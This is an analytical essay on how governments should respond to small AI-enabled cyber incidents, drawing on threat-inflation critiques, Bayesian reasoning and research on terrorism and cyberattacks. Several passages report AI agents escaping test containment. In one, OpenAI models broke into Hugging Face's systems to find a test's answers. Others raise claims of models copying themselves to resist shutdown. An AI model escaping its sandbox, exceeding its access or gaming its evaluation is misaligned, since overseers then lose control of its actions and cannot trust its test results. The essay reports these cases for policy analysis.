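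Sean Lawson, who studies how Americans talk about cyber threats, calls this story a script that American cybersecurity policy has followed for thirty years (*The Day After 2*, 2026). In the script, catastrophe is inevitable, the public will panic, and the federal government will act only afterward, unless fear of the scenario prompts it to act sooner. The news media then treat serious people's worry as evidence that the threat is serious.

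The name comes from *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war that 100 million Americans watched. President Reagan saw it before the broadcast and wrote in his diary that it had affected his thinking. In the early 1990s the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, turned "the day after" into a formal planning method and used it for a series of exercises about cyberattacks. The scenario in one study, published in 1996, was a devastating series of Iranian cyberattacks on Iran's neighbours and the United States. Thirty years later the United States is at war with Iran, and Lawson judges that cyberattacks have been the least effective of Iran's responses. Other exercises and films included Cyber ShockWave and American Blackout.

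Lawson (2026), in *The 9/11 Lesson for AI?*, argues that stories about exotic threats did harm by distracting officials from the real danger before September 11. In the 1990s officials worried about an "electronic Pearl Harbor", a phrase from 1991, and about terrorists with biological weapons. Lawson thinks they had too much imagination, whereas the usual explanation for the attacks is that they had too little. He objects to former officials who now cite September 11 as a reason to prepare for AI attacks.

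Lawson also doubts that the public would panic. His *Cybersecurity Discourse in the United States* devotes a chapter to what he calls exaggerated fears of panic, paralysis and social collapse. Sociologists who study disasters have generally found mass panic to be rare, but there are exceptions, such as the drivers who rushed to buy fuel after the Colonial Pipeline attack. In *The contagion of fear*, the software engineer Bryan Cantrill (2026) recalls a smaller one from his student days, when he and some friends ran into a crowded computer room and announced that a virus was spreading. People screamed, pulled out cables and fled. A few dozen students with unsaved essays are weak evidence of how a whole country would react. But even if the public stays calm, officials who expect panic may impose drastic measures to prevent it.

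Finally, Lawson argues that these stories benefit the people who tell them. He accepts that planning for emergencies is sensible, but compares the companies' exercises to sophisticated marketing aimed at Congress. This would be threat inflation, or presenting a danger as larger or more certain than the evidence supports. Anthropic's behaviour gives his argument some support. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for slower development, but the company is developing its systems twice as quickly as last year, according to a group cited in ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026).

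A speaker's interest is a reason to check a warning, but it doesn't make the warning false. Organisations that don't sell AI have issued warnings too. IBTimes UK's *Five Eyes Sounds Alarm Over AI Threat* (2026) describes one from the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Intelligence agencies also have an interest, because they have budgets to defend, but they don't share AI companies' wish to shape AI regulation in their own favour.

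### The case that AI hacking is manageable

A mild response may be right if the danger is smaller than the warnings suggest. Several security experts made that case in September 2026, after AI agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta broke out onto the open internet. *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade of the security firm SentinelOne, who took the break-ins seriously but said people were using them as an excuse for "AI doomer arguments".

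Some of the experts' objections were technical. A former Anthropic employee had said that nobody could unplug an advanced model because it would copy itself to thousands of computers. Matt Tait, who used to work for GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, replied that the most capable models need what are in effect supercomputers, which exist almost only in data centres. Amodei had warned that within six to twelve months a swarm of AI agents could take over the entire internet. Ciaran Martin, the former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, called this "not a credible warning", because Amodei had not explained how the swarm would break in, survive or escape the police.

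Matt Hartman, a former official at the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, said companies could already monitor what AI agents do, limit their permissions, and look for unusual behaviour. These controls make AI slower and less capable, but security teams are used to such trade-offs. Politicians may not be hearing from people with this kind of knowledge. Lee (2026) complained in *Secure What Is Already Here* that nobody in the room represented cybersecurity or incident response when prominent AI researchers briefed senators on extinction risks that month.

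Other specialists are less confident. In March, Kevin Mandia, Morgan Adamski and Alex Stamos said that AI was finding flaws faster than anyone could fix them and that most organisations were unprepared (Otto, 2026, *Security leaders say the next two years are going to be 'insane'*). Tait's argument also applies only to the largest models, and criminals can download weaker ones. The two views conflict less than they seem to, because a control can exist without anyone using it. Official advice issued in December by CISA and several European agencies falls between them, describing familiar kinds of attack that now move faster and reach further (Otto, 2026, *AI hacking frameworks are speeding up cyberattacks*).

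The optimists also want governments to act. Experts who spoke to Johnson criticised the lack of federal oversight and of independent checks on AI companies. They think governments are neglecting dull but effective measures while public debate concentrates on apocalyptic risks.

### Rare extremes and false alarms

Even if governments ignore nearly every AI incident, they may still be dangerous to provoke. Suppose there are 20 incidents a year, and each has only a 1 percent chance of setting off an extreme response. The chance of at least one extreme response is:

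In one year: 1 − 0.99^20 ≈ 18 percent

In five years: 1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63 percent

Someone who studied the typical incident would conclude that governments do too little, and would be right about 99 incidents in 100. The one exception could still do more harm than the other 99 combined. A government may already have responded strongly once. Illingworth and Gayr report in *Slow Takes* that the US government pulled Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's most capable public model, offline soon after its release in June 2026.

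Sceptics can reply that the chance of an extreme response is unlikely to stay at 1 percent per incident, because each incident that passes quietly may make the next easier to ignore. If the chance fell by a tenth after every incident, the total probability would stay below 10 percent however many followed. Such a decline is plausible for a stream of similar break-ins, and states have usually shown restraint after cyberattacks. It is less plausible if an incident is of a new kind, or if several together look like the start of a trend.

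The other difficulty is that exaggerated warnings may make an overreaction more likely. *The Day After 2* calls the old script a failure, but an earlier paper by Lawson, *Beyond Cyber-Doom*, says that such tactics seemed to have worked. They had helped produce a White House "cybersecurity czar", a military Cyber Command and several bills in Congress, even though the predicted catastrophe had not happened. Those measures may have been worthwhile, but if warnings can help create a military command, they might also build support for a harmful law that would then need only an incident to pass.

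An incident blamed on AI might not involve AI. On October 11, 2026, hackers attacked refrigeration systems in French supermarkets. The AI critic Gary Marcus wrote that AI agents "may have" helped, and a professor quoted in the press said an AI laboratory's experiment might have caused the attack. Lawson (2026), in *The Rhetoric of AI Panic*, found little evidence for either idea. Experts had told Politico that the hackers most likely used traditional methods on devices that their owners had needlessly exposed to the internet. Gwern expects people to use ambiguity about an incident to dismiss it, but in this case ambiguity made the incident look more alarming.

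Lawson would reply that fear appeals often backfire, and that a public that has heard thirty years of false alarms may stop listening. Defenders of the companies' exercises can also say that a law drafted calmly in advance should be better than one written in the week after an attack. That depends on who drafts it, because Congress could end up relying on proposals from the companies it was trying to regulate when it had the least time to examine them.

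## The view that a strong response to a small attack can be right

People who defend strong responses to small AI incidents think a government should fit its response to the danger that an attack reveals, which may be far larger than the damage the attack did. Similarly, a sensible bank would replace a vault that a burglar had managed to open, even if he took only a single coin.

Risk researchers have long argued about how much one accident should count. Some proposed measuring an accident's impact on society as N^α, where N is the number of deaths. With α above 1, one large accident is worse than many small ones with the same total deaths. If α is 1.2, for example, an accident that kills 100 people is as bad as about 251 separate deaths. *Modeling the Societal Impact of Fatal Accidents* argues that no formula based only on deaths is good enough, partly because accidents are also signals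 about the future. A coach crash may kill dozens of people without revealing anything new about the risks of coach travel. The 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania did harm that AI Impacts' *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023) calls too small to measure, but it showed that a reactor's operators could lose control of it.

Regulators responded by reforming operator training and emergency planning, and these reforms fit the danger the accident revealed. It is harder to say whether the wider reaction fit that danger. Nobody began building a new nuclear plant in the United States for decades, but AI Impacts notes that utilities had cancelled many planned plants before the accident.

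The breach at Hugging Face in July 2026 is a similar case involving AI. During an internal test, OpenAI's models escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, records that they stole no customer data. Fortune's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026) reports that they were looking for the answers to the test and carried out tens of thousands of actions under a plan that no human had written. The damage was minor, so the case for a strong response rests on the capabilities the models showed.

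### Revising the odds after an incident

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, shows when this argument works. In the earlier example of the attack on a regional payment network, the $2 billion monitoring scheme would cut the risk of a $10 billion attack by two fifths. Before the incident, analysts put the yearly chance of that larger attack at 10 percent.

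Suppose they had reached the 10 percent figure by multiplying two estimates. The first was a 12.5 percent chance that some hostile group had an AI system capable of the larger attack, and the second was an 80 percent chance that a group with such a system would use it within a year.

The analysts now ask how surprising the small attack is. If a group has the capability, they think there was a 40 percent chance of seeing an incident like this one during the year, perhaps as a rehearsal. If no group has it, a lucky hacker might still have managed the attack, but the chance was only 2 percent. The probability that a group has the capability becomes:

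(0.125 × 0.40) ÷ (0.125 × 0.40 + 0.875 × 0.02) ≈ 0.74

The yearly chance of the larger attack is now 0.74 × 0.8, or about 59 percent, so the expected loss has risen from $1 billion a year to $5.9 billion. The scheme would save about $2.4 billion a year, up from $400 million before the incident, so it is now worth its cost.

Nearly all of this depends on the incident being 20 times as likely if a group has the capability. If lucky hackers caused such outages in 20 percent of years, the same calculation would give a probability of only 22 percent that a group has the capability, and the scheme would save about $700 million. Even a spectacular attack may therefore justify very little if people with ordinary tools could already have carried it out.

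People who start with different beliefs will also draw different conclusions. Someone who already thought there was a 70 percent chance that a group had the capability would have wanted the scheme before anything happened. *What Makes a Warning Shot?*, an essay from the summer of 2026, points out that little about the Hugging Face hack was new. Specialists who knew that had little reason to change their minds after the incident, but a senator who had not been following the subject may have had good reason to.

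### When the incident may be a fake

The calculation is only sound if the attack accurately reflects what attackers can do. But someone who wants to provoke a government has good reason to make attackers seem more capable than they are. For example, an insider with stolen passwords might shut down the payment network and make it look like the work of an advanced AI system.

If the incident was staged in that way, it reveals nothing about the capability, and the probability should stay at 12.5 percent. If it was genuine, the probability is 74 percent. Analysts who are unsure should take an average of the two, weighted by how likely they think each explanation is. With a 50 percent chance of fakery, that gives:

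0.5 × 0.74 + 0.5 × 0.125 ≈ 0.43

The justified response shrinks in step:

| Chance that the incident was staged | Chance that a group has the capability | Expected loss per year | What the scheme would save per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 74% | $5.9 billion | $2.4 billion |
| 25% | 59% | $4.7 billion | $1.9 billion |
| 50% | 43% | $3.5 billion | $1.4 billion |
| 75% | 28% | $2.2 billion | $0.9 billion |
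| 100% | 12.5% | $1.0 billion | $0.4 billion |

The $2 billion scheme stops being worthwhile once the chance that the incident was staged passes about 19 percent. But even at 50 percent, the government could justify spending more than three times as much as it did before the incident. Suspicion is therefore a reason to scale back the planned response, but not to abandon it unless the government is nearly certain that the incident was staged.

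The right response depends on which part of the incident was fake. If a state carried out the attack with a powerful AI system and framed its rival, the attack still proves that somebody has such a system, which is a reason for monitoring. But a military strike on the rival would hit a country that had no part in the attack.

A real attack can also mislead if the attackers chose it to cause alarm. A weak group that finds a single flaw has good reason to use it as dramatically as it can. If that raised the chance of seeing such an incident when attackers lack the capability from 2 to 10 percent, the probability that they have it would be 36 percent after the incident, and the scheme would save only about $1.2 billion. Overgaard (1994), in *The Scale of Terrorist Attacks as a Signal of Resources*, modelled this problem for terrorism. In the model, the government does not know how strong the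 group is and judges its strength by the size of its attacks. The best retaliation depends on that strength, so the group has an incentive to look stronger than it is.

A government may have good reason to respond strongly to a small attack when it cannot tell how strong the attacker is. Spaniel (2019), in *Rational Overreaction to Terrorism*, considers a government that does not know whether a group's audience sympathises with it. Weak groups sometimes attack in order to look strong. If the government always held back for fear of being provoked, they could bluff safely, so it sometimes responds with a large operation even though it knows it may be overreacting. Hendel (2012), in *Look like the innocent flower, but be the serpent under't*, models terrorist organisations that want to grow and that consider the likely government response when planning their first attacks. A strong group may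 prefer to look weak, so a series of small attacks is not good evidence that the group behind them is weak.

In these models the government has to guess, so information is valuable. *Terrorist Signalling and the Value of Intelligence* (Arce and Sandler, 2007) measures the value of intelligence by the regret it avoids. The government may regret conceding to a group that would not have attacked again, or refusing a militant group that returns with worse attacks. The payment example allows a similar calculation. At a 25 percent chance that the attack was faked, the government would reject the scheme. If investigators could establish whether the attack was genuine, there would be a 75 percent chance that it was, and the government could then adopt a scheme worth $370 million a year more than it costs. The investigation would be worth about $280 million, while each month of waiting would sacrifice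 about $30 million if the attack was genuine. On those numbers, waiting a few months would be worthwhile unless the larger attack is likely to come immediately.

AI companies may also benefit from the publicity when an incident shows what their models can do. That possible motive gives fairly little reason to doubt the Hugging Face breach, because the victim reported it five days before OpenAI did.

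### Shocks and blocked policies

A second argument for responding strongly to a small attack is that the attack may let a government adopt a measure it already knew was worthwhile but could not pass. The political scientist John Kingdon argued that major policy changes need an undeniable problem, a workable proposal and favourable politics at the same time. A focusing event, such as an attack, supplies the problem and can change the politics, because opponents who used to block a measure quietly must now do so while frightened voters are watching. The response may look disproportionate to the attack only because the government should have adopted the measure years earlier.

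Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a study for the London policy institute Chatham House, apply this idea to international rules on AI. They think such rules are stuck because the United States and China both put national advantage ahead of cooperation, and that rapid progress may become possible only after a crisis. They do not wish for one. Past crises, they write, have often produced "governance of some kind" but have not reliably produced good governance. From earlier crises they draw four factors that affect the outcome:

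- Framing: whether people see an isolated failure or a shared threat that calls for exceptional measures.
- Authority: whether someone can take decisions quickly, and whether others accept that person's right to do so.
- Institutional pathways: whether there are already laws, forums or emergency procedures through which to act.
- Incentives: whether enough powerful groups want to keep a reform after the crisis has passed.

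In the financial crisis of 2007–08, all four factors were favourable. Banks failed and credit froze in every major economy at once, which gave governments the same reason to cooperate, and regulators understood how the trouble had spread. Central banks and finance ministries already existed and had emergency powers. Governments then agreed stricter capital rules for banks, known as Basel III, and created the Financial Stability Board to watch for new dangers. Chatham House concludes that a response works best when it can use existing institutions and expertise. But it also notes that poorer countries had little say over rules that affected them.

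The study's second case is WannaCry, a malicious program that locked computers' files and demanded a ransom. In May 2017 it infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day. It cost Britain's National Health Service £92 million and the world about $8 billion. An independent researcher stopped it by buying a web domain. Because the problem was narrow and technical, specialists in companies and in Britain's new National Cyber Security Centre could work together informally, without waiting for political leaders. Britain then centralised its handling of cyber crises, but few international rules followed, because no international body had the authority to make them. Chatham House concludes that countries should build national technical teams and, separately, agree in advance how they will communicate when an attack crosses borders. Of the three cases, this one most resembles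 an AI-assisted cyberattack, and Britain's administrative reform hardly looks like an overreaction.

COVID-19 did far more harm than WannaCry but led to less cooperation than its scale seemed to demand. Governments argued over where the virus came from, expert advice became partisan, and countries competed for vaccines. The World Health Organization could not enforce anything. Chatham House treats the pandemic as a warning that even an enormous crisis can fail to produce lasting rules when institutions are weak and people disagree about the cause. The same could easily happen after an AI attack of uncertain origin.

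Three cases chosen for their differences can illustrate how the factors work, but they can't show how often a crisis leads to good policy. The study also deliberately leaves good governance undefined, so a useless surveillance law that lasted for decades could count as durable reform, though it would fail the cost test. Its examples of crises that changed policy include the September 11 attacks, which people who fear overreaction cite as a crisis that led to harmful policy. Alarming language and the power to bypass vetoes speed up a response whether or not it is good.

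### When a shock leads to an international agreement

The history of nuclear accidents suggests that severity alone does not produce treaties. After the Chernobyl disaster in April 1986, governments negotiated two binding conventions in about five months, one on early warning and one on assistance. Fallout had crossed many borders, and nobody could seriously dispute where it came from. The International Atomic Energy Agency already had the experts to draft a text, and the Soviet Union was a member. Three Mile Island, which harmed no other country, had led to no treaty. The Fukushima accident of 2011 received the same top severity rating as Chernobyl but led only to a non-binding plan.

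The ozone treaty of 1987 came two years after the discovery of the ozone hole. By then the United Nations Environment Programme had spent years preparing for an agreement, and the chemical company DuPont had found profitable substitutes for the gases responsible. The comparison suggests that a shock leads to agreement when its cause is clear, the harm crosses borders, a trusted institution exists, a solution is ready and the main powers want roughly the same thing.

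A small AI attack might meet none of these conditions. There is no AI equivalent of the atomic energy agency, the cause could stay in dispute for months, and the leading powers are rivals. Such an attack is therefore more likely to change one country's laws than to produce a treaty, and the fear of falling behind rivals makes even national laws harder to change.

An institution created in response to a small warning can be useful later. After Three Mile Island, the American nuclear industry founded an institute to inspect plants and compare their performance. When Chernobyl created demand for a similar body worldwide, the institute became the model for it.

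### Preparing for a warning shot

Some researchers now think a dangerous AI system might give some warning before it is too late to stop it, though early writers on AI safety often assumed otherwise. Developers replace their models often, and a model can be brilliant at one task and poor at another, so one might attempt something dangerous and fail in public. If that is likely, it makes sense to decide beforehand what each kind of incident would justify. Analysts could write down how surprising an incident would be with and without a given capability, as in the payment example, before they know which answer would suit them. However, people who have spent years preparing for a warning shot may be quick to see one in an ambiguous event.

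Chatham House recommends having draft treaties ready. Its model is the 2016 Kigali Amendment, an agreement to phase down a group of gases used in refrigeration. An American-led draft had existed for years before it was politically possible to adopt it. For AI, the study suggests settling the main obligations in advance and writing the other parts as modules, so that governments can choose those that fit the crisis. It also recommends emergency powers that start only under predefined conditions and remain subject to the courts.

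One objection is that a shock helps bad policies as much as good ones. In the 1990s, mad cow disease and the cloning of Dolly the sheep alarmed Europeans. Neither had much to do with genetically modified crops, and Dolly harmed nobody. But opposition to those crops rose sharply in many European countries between 1996 and 1999, supermarkets stopped selling them, and national bans grew into a lasting European moratorium. AI Impacts lists both events as contributing to that result, although it is less confident about examples it did not study in depth.

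People with very different aims used the Hugging Face breach to promote them. Within two days of OpenAI's disclosure, members of the House of Representatives had proposed letting the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*, 2026). The following week OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was in Washington to press for the rapid release of the model involved, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026). The chipmaker Nvidia launched an alliance of more than 40 organisations to promote open AI tools for defence, which Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* described as mostly a lobbying effort. But the alliance had a real grievance, because the government had made American companies limit their models' cybersecurity abilities and Hugging Face therefore had to defend itself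 with Chinese models.

Supporters of preparation reply that governments are more likely to adopt a proposal that is ready when a shock comes, so people with good proposals should finish them early. The Iraq war supports the claim about readiness, because the faction that won had its plan ready before the September 11 attacks. But it weakens the case for preparing early, because it shows that the policy a government adopts this way may be a bad one.

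Preparing a proposal in advance at least gives critics who can see it time to find its faults. LaCasse reported in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* that, by September 2026, three senators from both parties were negotiating an AI safety bill. Opponents can criticize a published bill line by line before the next incident, but they can't do this with the scenarios that AI executives are working through in private.

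## Do states overreact? Evidence from terrorism and cyberattacks

One way to test whether governments usually overreact or do too little is to count how often they responded harshly over a long record of attacks. There is no such record yet for AI-enabled attacks, but researchers have counted how governments responded to decades of terrorism and asked thousands of people how they would want their government to respond to a cyberattack.

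Accounts of provocation often fail to distinguish three claims: that attackers intend to provoke, that states respond harshly, and that this response helps the attackers. Any of these can be true without the others. For example, a government may crack down after an attack that nobody meant as a provocation, or a group may be destroyed by the crackdown it wanted.

Famous cases are a poor guide to how often provocation works. People remember internment in Northern Ireland because the government reacted so strongly, while provocations that governments ignore leave few traces. Suppose that groups attempt 100 provocations and ten succeed. If later writers discuss nine of the successes but only three of the 90 failures, their readers will find 12 attempts and conclude that provocation works three times in four, when the true rate is one in ten.

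### How often states use force

Carter (2013), in *Provocation and the Strategy of Terrorist and Guerilla Attacks*, avoided much of this problem by starting from a list of attacks instead of a list of crackdowns. He used records of more than 9,700 attacks by domestic groups in Western Europe between 1950 and 2004, which include how the government responded to each one, if at all. He classed attacks on soldiers or police as guerrilla attacks and attacks on anyone else as terrorist attacks. He counted a response as forceful only if the army, police or secret services used physical force in direct reaction to that attack.

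By this measure, democratic governments responded forcefully to about 1 percent of terrorist attacks and nearly 10 percent of guerrilla attacks. Both kinds of attack killed or injured between 1.2 and 1.3 people on average, so severity does not explain the difference. Carter thinks governments respond to terrorism less often because they have less information about who attacked. Soldiers under fire can often see who is shooting, whereas a government relying on witnesses may not know whom to hit. Governments were also less likely to use force after an attack on their own troops or police if they did not know which group was responsible.

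More casualties made states more likely to respond to terrorist attacks with force. If the government knew who was responsible, an attack with 27 victims was about 350 percent more likely to draw a forceful response than an attack with one. But if the chance after a one-victim attack was close to the 1 percent average, the chance after a 27-victim attack was still below 5 percent.

After attacks on the security forces, a forceful response was more likely when right-wing parties held more cabinet posts. The estimated chance was about 1 percent when they held 28 percent of posts, about 4 percent when they held 47 percent (the average), and about 7 percent when they held 65 percent. This fits Kydd and Walter's expectation that hard-line governments are easier to provoke.

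Carter's figures are good evidence that governments do not retaliate automatically. They are much weaker evidence that governments do too little, because an attack that injures one person may require only an ordinary police investigation. Carter did not compare the downsides of any response with the harm it prevented, so his figures show how often governments responded harshly but not how often their response was wrong.

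The measure also leaves out some of the most lasting responses. During these decades West Germany, France, Spain, Italy and the United Kingdom all passed laws that gave their security forces far greater powers, but none of those laws counts as a forceful response to an attack. Internment probably wouldn't count either, because it was a general policy rather than a response to a single attack.

Western European governments rarely used force in response to terrorist attacks on civilians, but when they did, it was often badly aimed. On average, only 22 percent of the damage fell on members of the group responsible, compared with 53 percent after guerrilla attacks. Carter counted deaths, injuries and arrests as damage, and treated an arrest without a conviction as harm to a civilian. In March 1978, for example, Italian police arrested many people after a series of attacks by the Red Brigades,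 a left-wing group, and then had to release them for lack of evidence.

Western European states may also be the most likely to show restraint. Using data from many countries between 1981 and 2011, Blankenship found that states with little bureaucratic capacity were the most likely to answer terrorism with repression. Carter also found that the richer countries in his data were less likely to respond to guerrilla attacks with force.

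Blankenship found no clear effect from constraints on executive power. This fits poorly with Kydd and Walter's expectation that a government wholly bound by law would never retaliate indiscriminately. However, few governments are bound that tightly, and Blankenship's study does not rule out an effect.

### Whether attackers want a harsh response

Some groups have plainly wanted the state to overreact. Members of ETA reasoned that attacks on hated officials would provoke the Spanish government into retaliating against Basques in general, who would then protest in the streets. In January 1972 Andreas Baader, a leader of the Red Army Faction in West Germany, opened a letter to the press with a quotation from Marighella. The group's leaders wanted the police to be brutal, but in 1971 they had also warned against being pushed into confrontations that could only end in defeat.

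Mihell-Hale (2024), in *Calibrated Killing*, compared ten groups' own documents with data on their attacks. He chose two groups for each of Kydd and Walter's five strategies, including provocation, and concluded that a group's strategy strongly influenced its targets, its weapons and how many people it tried to hurt. Because he selected groups typical of each strategy, his study can show that some groups provoke deliberately but not how common such groups are.

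Carter tried to infer terrorist groups' intentions from their behaviour across Western Europe. If a group wants to provoke a crackdown that hurts bystanders, it should choose the kind of attack most likely to do so, but only if it expects to survive the response. He therefore looked at what had happened the last time the government responded forcefully to each kind of attack. Groups were more likely to attack soldiers and police if the previous crackdown had harmed many civilians, but only while the group's own losses were small. The chance of such an attack fell sharply once a group could expect to lose more than about three members.

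In four of the five countries with the most violence (Britain, Germany, Spain and Italy), attacks on the security forces rose and fell together with damaging government responses. France was the exception, because it rarely responded with force. Carter's statistical model correctly predicted 84 percent of the groups' decisions, compared with 62 percent for a version in which groups ignored the government's likely response.

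He concludes that groups use guerrilla attacks to provoke governments and terrorist attacks to avoid a forceful response. This is surprising, because most writing on provocation is about terrorism. In the later journal version, *Provocation and the Strategy of Terrorist and Guerrilla Attacks* (2015), he softens the first claim, writing that guerrilla attacks are "sometimes" associated with provocation.

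That caution is justified because a crackdown that hurts civilians makes people angry, and some of them may join the group or want revenge on the police. Attacks on the police would then increase even if nobody were trying to provoke another crackdown.

The theory behind the study also uses "provocation" in an unusual way. In Carter's main model, the government uses force only if more than half of the damage will fall on the group. The group attacks anyway if

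α < ½ + (c − k) ÷ 2π

where α is the share of the damage that falls on the group, c is the value of the attack to the group, k is what the attack costs it, and π is the total damage that the response does. Suppose that c − k is 3 and π is 10. The group will then attack as long as less than 65 percent of the damage falls on its members. If the share is 60 percent, the response costs the group 6 and harms bystanders by 4, which the model counts as a gain for the group. Its net loss from the response is 2, so it still comes out ahead by 1.

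But the group would have had a net gain of 3 if the government had done nothing. In this model the attack is worthwhile despite the response, and the government is right to respond. Provocation in the ordinary sense requires a government to act against its own interest. Carter also describes a second version in which holding back hurts the government politically. A government under this pressure might use force even when most of the damage would fall on bystanders, which is what the group would want.

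### Whether a harsh response helps the attackers

The evidence here is mixed. Carter cites a study of Israel's demolition of Palestinian homes whose results match what the theory of provocation predicts. It found that indiscriminate demolitions were associated with more suicide attacks afterwards, but that suicide attacks fell when the army destroyed the homes of people it knew to be members of armed groups.

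Evidence from Chechnya suggests the opposite. *Does Indiscriminate Violence Incite Insurgent Attacks?* (Lyall 2009) compared Chechen villages that Russian artillery shelled between 2000 and 2005 with similar villages that it did not shell. Insurgent attacks fell by 24 percent in the shelled villages relative to the others. This suggests that brutality sometimes suppresses violence, at least locally and for a while, but it does not make the shelling proportionate, because the harm to the villagers counts whatever the insurgents did next. The studies of demolitions and shelling also measured different things, and neither shows much about support for a cause over decades, which may matter more to a group like ETA than the number of attacks next month.

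Fortna (2015), in *Do Terrorists Win?*, examined whether terrorism helps rebel groups over the whole course of a conflict. She compared groups that used terrorism, which she defined as deliberately indiscriminate violence against civilians, with groups that did not, in civil wars fought between 1989 and 2004. Those that used it were less likely to win or to obtain a negotiated settlement, but their wars lasted longer. Groups may turn to terrorism because they are already losing, which would bias the comparison. Fortna adjusted for the rebels' strength, but this cannot remove the problem completely.

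Her study does not isolate the effect of provocation, because a terrorist campaign can fail for reasons unrelated to the government's response. Still, if provocation regularly delivered the gains its advocates promised, groups that attack civilians should achieve more than they do. Her results and Carter's together suggest that such attacks may help a group survive, partly because they so rarely draw a forceful response, without bringing it much closer to its goals.

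An attacker's failure does not mean the state's response did more good than harm. A government can waste billions of dollars or imprison hundreds of innocent people while defeating a group that was never going to win.

### What attacks do to public opinion

The view that governments will overreact relies heavily on the idea that frightened voters will push them to. Godefroidt's *How Terrorism Does (and Does Not) Affect Citizens' Political Attitudes* combined the results of 326 studies from 1985 to 2020, with more than 400,000 respondents in about 30 countries. Terrorism had an average correlation of 0.126 with hostility towards outgroups such as immigrants and Muslims, and 0.131 with conservative attitudes, including support for tougher security policies. Its correlation with rallying around the nation and its leaders was 0.090. A correlation of 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect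 one.

These effects are small. Godefroidt illustrates them with a scale on which people rate their feelings towards a group from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). On average, terrorism would move someone who felt neutral about illegal immigrants from 50 to about 43.

Even that estimate may be too high. Many of the studies only asked people how worried they were about terrorism and what they thought about politics. People who already dislike immigrants may worry more about terrorism, so a correlation doesn't show that terrorism caused the dislike. Studies of this type found an average correlation of 0.167 for hostility towards outgroups, compared with 0.090 in experiments and 0.089 in studies that followed people over time or compared them before and after an attack. Using the same conversion, the results from these stronger designs imply a shift of about 5 points instead of 7.

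The effect on people's willingness to give up civil liberties for security was larger, at 0.164. This may be Godefroidt's most important figure for AI, because a government that wants to expand surveillance needs voters to accept that trade.

The rally effect depended heavily on September 11. Studies explicitly about those attacks found an average correlation of 0.224, compared with 0.061 for the rest. In Israel, which has had far more experience of terrorism than most countries, the effect was practically zero. Naegel, Nivette and Czymara (2024), in *Do jihadist terrorist attacks cause changes in institutional trust*, similarly concluded that much of the evidence from Europe that attacks increase trust in governments came from unusual cases, such as the 2015 attack on the French magazine Charlie Hebdo, and they doubt that it applies everywhere.

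A few reactions can be much larger than the average, though, and a leader who wants to start a war needs voters to rally only once, as Americans did in 2001.

Almost all of this research also studies the wrong population for testing Bueno de Mesquita and Dickson's model, in which a harsh response turns the community that the attackers claim to represent against the government. Only 15 of the 326 studies surveyed members of minority groups, and only seven took place outside the West. We therefore know a fair amount about how attacks affect the majority, whose anger might push a government into a crackdown, but much less about how the crackdown affects the people subjected to it.

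The kind of emotion matters as well as its strength. *Terrified or Enraged?* describes an experiment that showed 5,499 Americans news about different kinds of terrorist attack and encouraged some of them to feel particular emotions. Anger was the most common reaction, and people the experiment made angrier were more likely to support retaliation. Social media posts after 16 real attacks in the United States were also mostly angry. Godefroidt reports that researchers generally associate anger with support for riskier measures such as military action, and fear with support for precautions such as deporting immigrants.

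### Do people treat cyberattacks differently?

Most AI incidents will probably look more like cyberattacks than bombings, and the evidence for restraint is stronger for cyberattacks. In *Cyber Terrorism and Public Support for Retaliation*, Shandler, Gross and colleagues (2021) showed 2,028 people in the United States, Britain and Israel television news reports of attacks on critical infrastructure, some by hackers and others by conventional terrorists. Among the cyberattacks, only those that killed people produced strong support for retaliation. Anger again linked seeing the reports to wanting retaliation.

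Kreps and Das, in *Warring from the virtual to the real*, also found that Americans were far more willing to support airstrikes after a cyberattack that killed Americans than after one that did only economic damage. Agreement between the two political parties on who was responsible increased support for retaliation by less, but it did so for a wider range of responses.

These results don't show whether people are reacting to the damage or to the weapon. In *Escalation Firebreaks in the Cyber, Conventional, and Nuclear Domains*, Kreps and Schneider (2019) tested this by asking Americans about attacks that had the same effects but used different means. People were less willing to retaliate with force against a cyberattack, even when they thought the damage was comparable. Kreps and Schneider call this reluctance a firebreak, after the strips of bare ground that stop a forest fire from spreading.

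This kind of firebreak exists only because people believe in it. Slides from the Hoover Institution (2020) quote a definition of escalation as what happens when a conflict crosses thresholds that at least one participant considers significant, and argue that creating and managing such thresholds is vital to American cyber strategy. The findings of Shandler and colleagues suggest that a cyberattack with many deaths would strain the firebreak, because people would no longer be content with a mild response, though they might still want a milder one than after a bombing with the same death toll.

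Whether people call an attack terrorism may also matter, because governments often have special powers to fight terrorism. *Public Opinion & Cyber-Terrorism*, which Shandler also worked on, found that people in three countries were reluctant to call attacks by unknown attackers or hacker collectives "terrorism". However, they used the word as readily for the release of sensitive data as for attacks that caused explosions. A harmless-looking leak could therefore give a government public support for using its terrorism powers, even if almost nobody wanted an airstrike.

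Crisis games, in which players take the roles of officials, give a similar impression. The Monkey Cage's *Frankly, the United States is under attack* (2018) describes games and a survey about a cyber crisis between rival powers. Players in the role of Chinese leaders preferred to wait, gather intelligence and lobby other countries. Of 800 people surveyed online, about 52 percent chose to de-escalate, 30 percent chose a minor diplomatic or economic escalation, and 18 percent chose an escalatory attack. But a government might behave very differently if people in that last group held its important posts.

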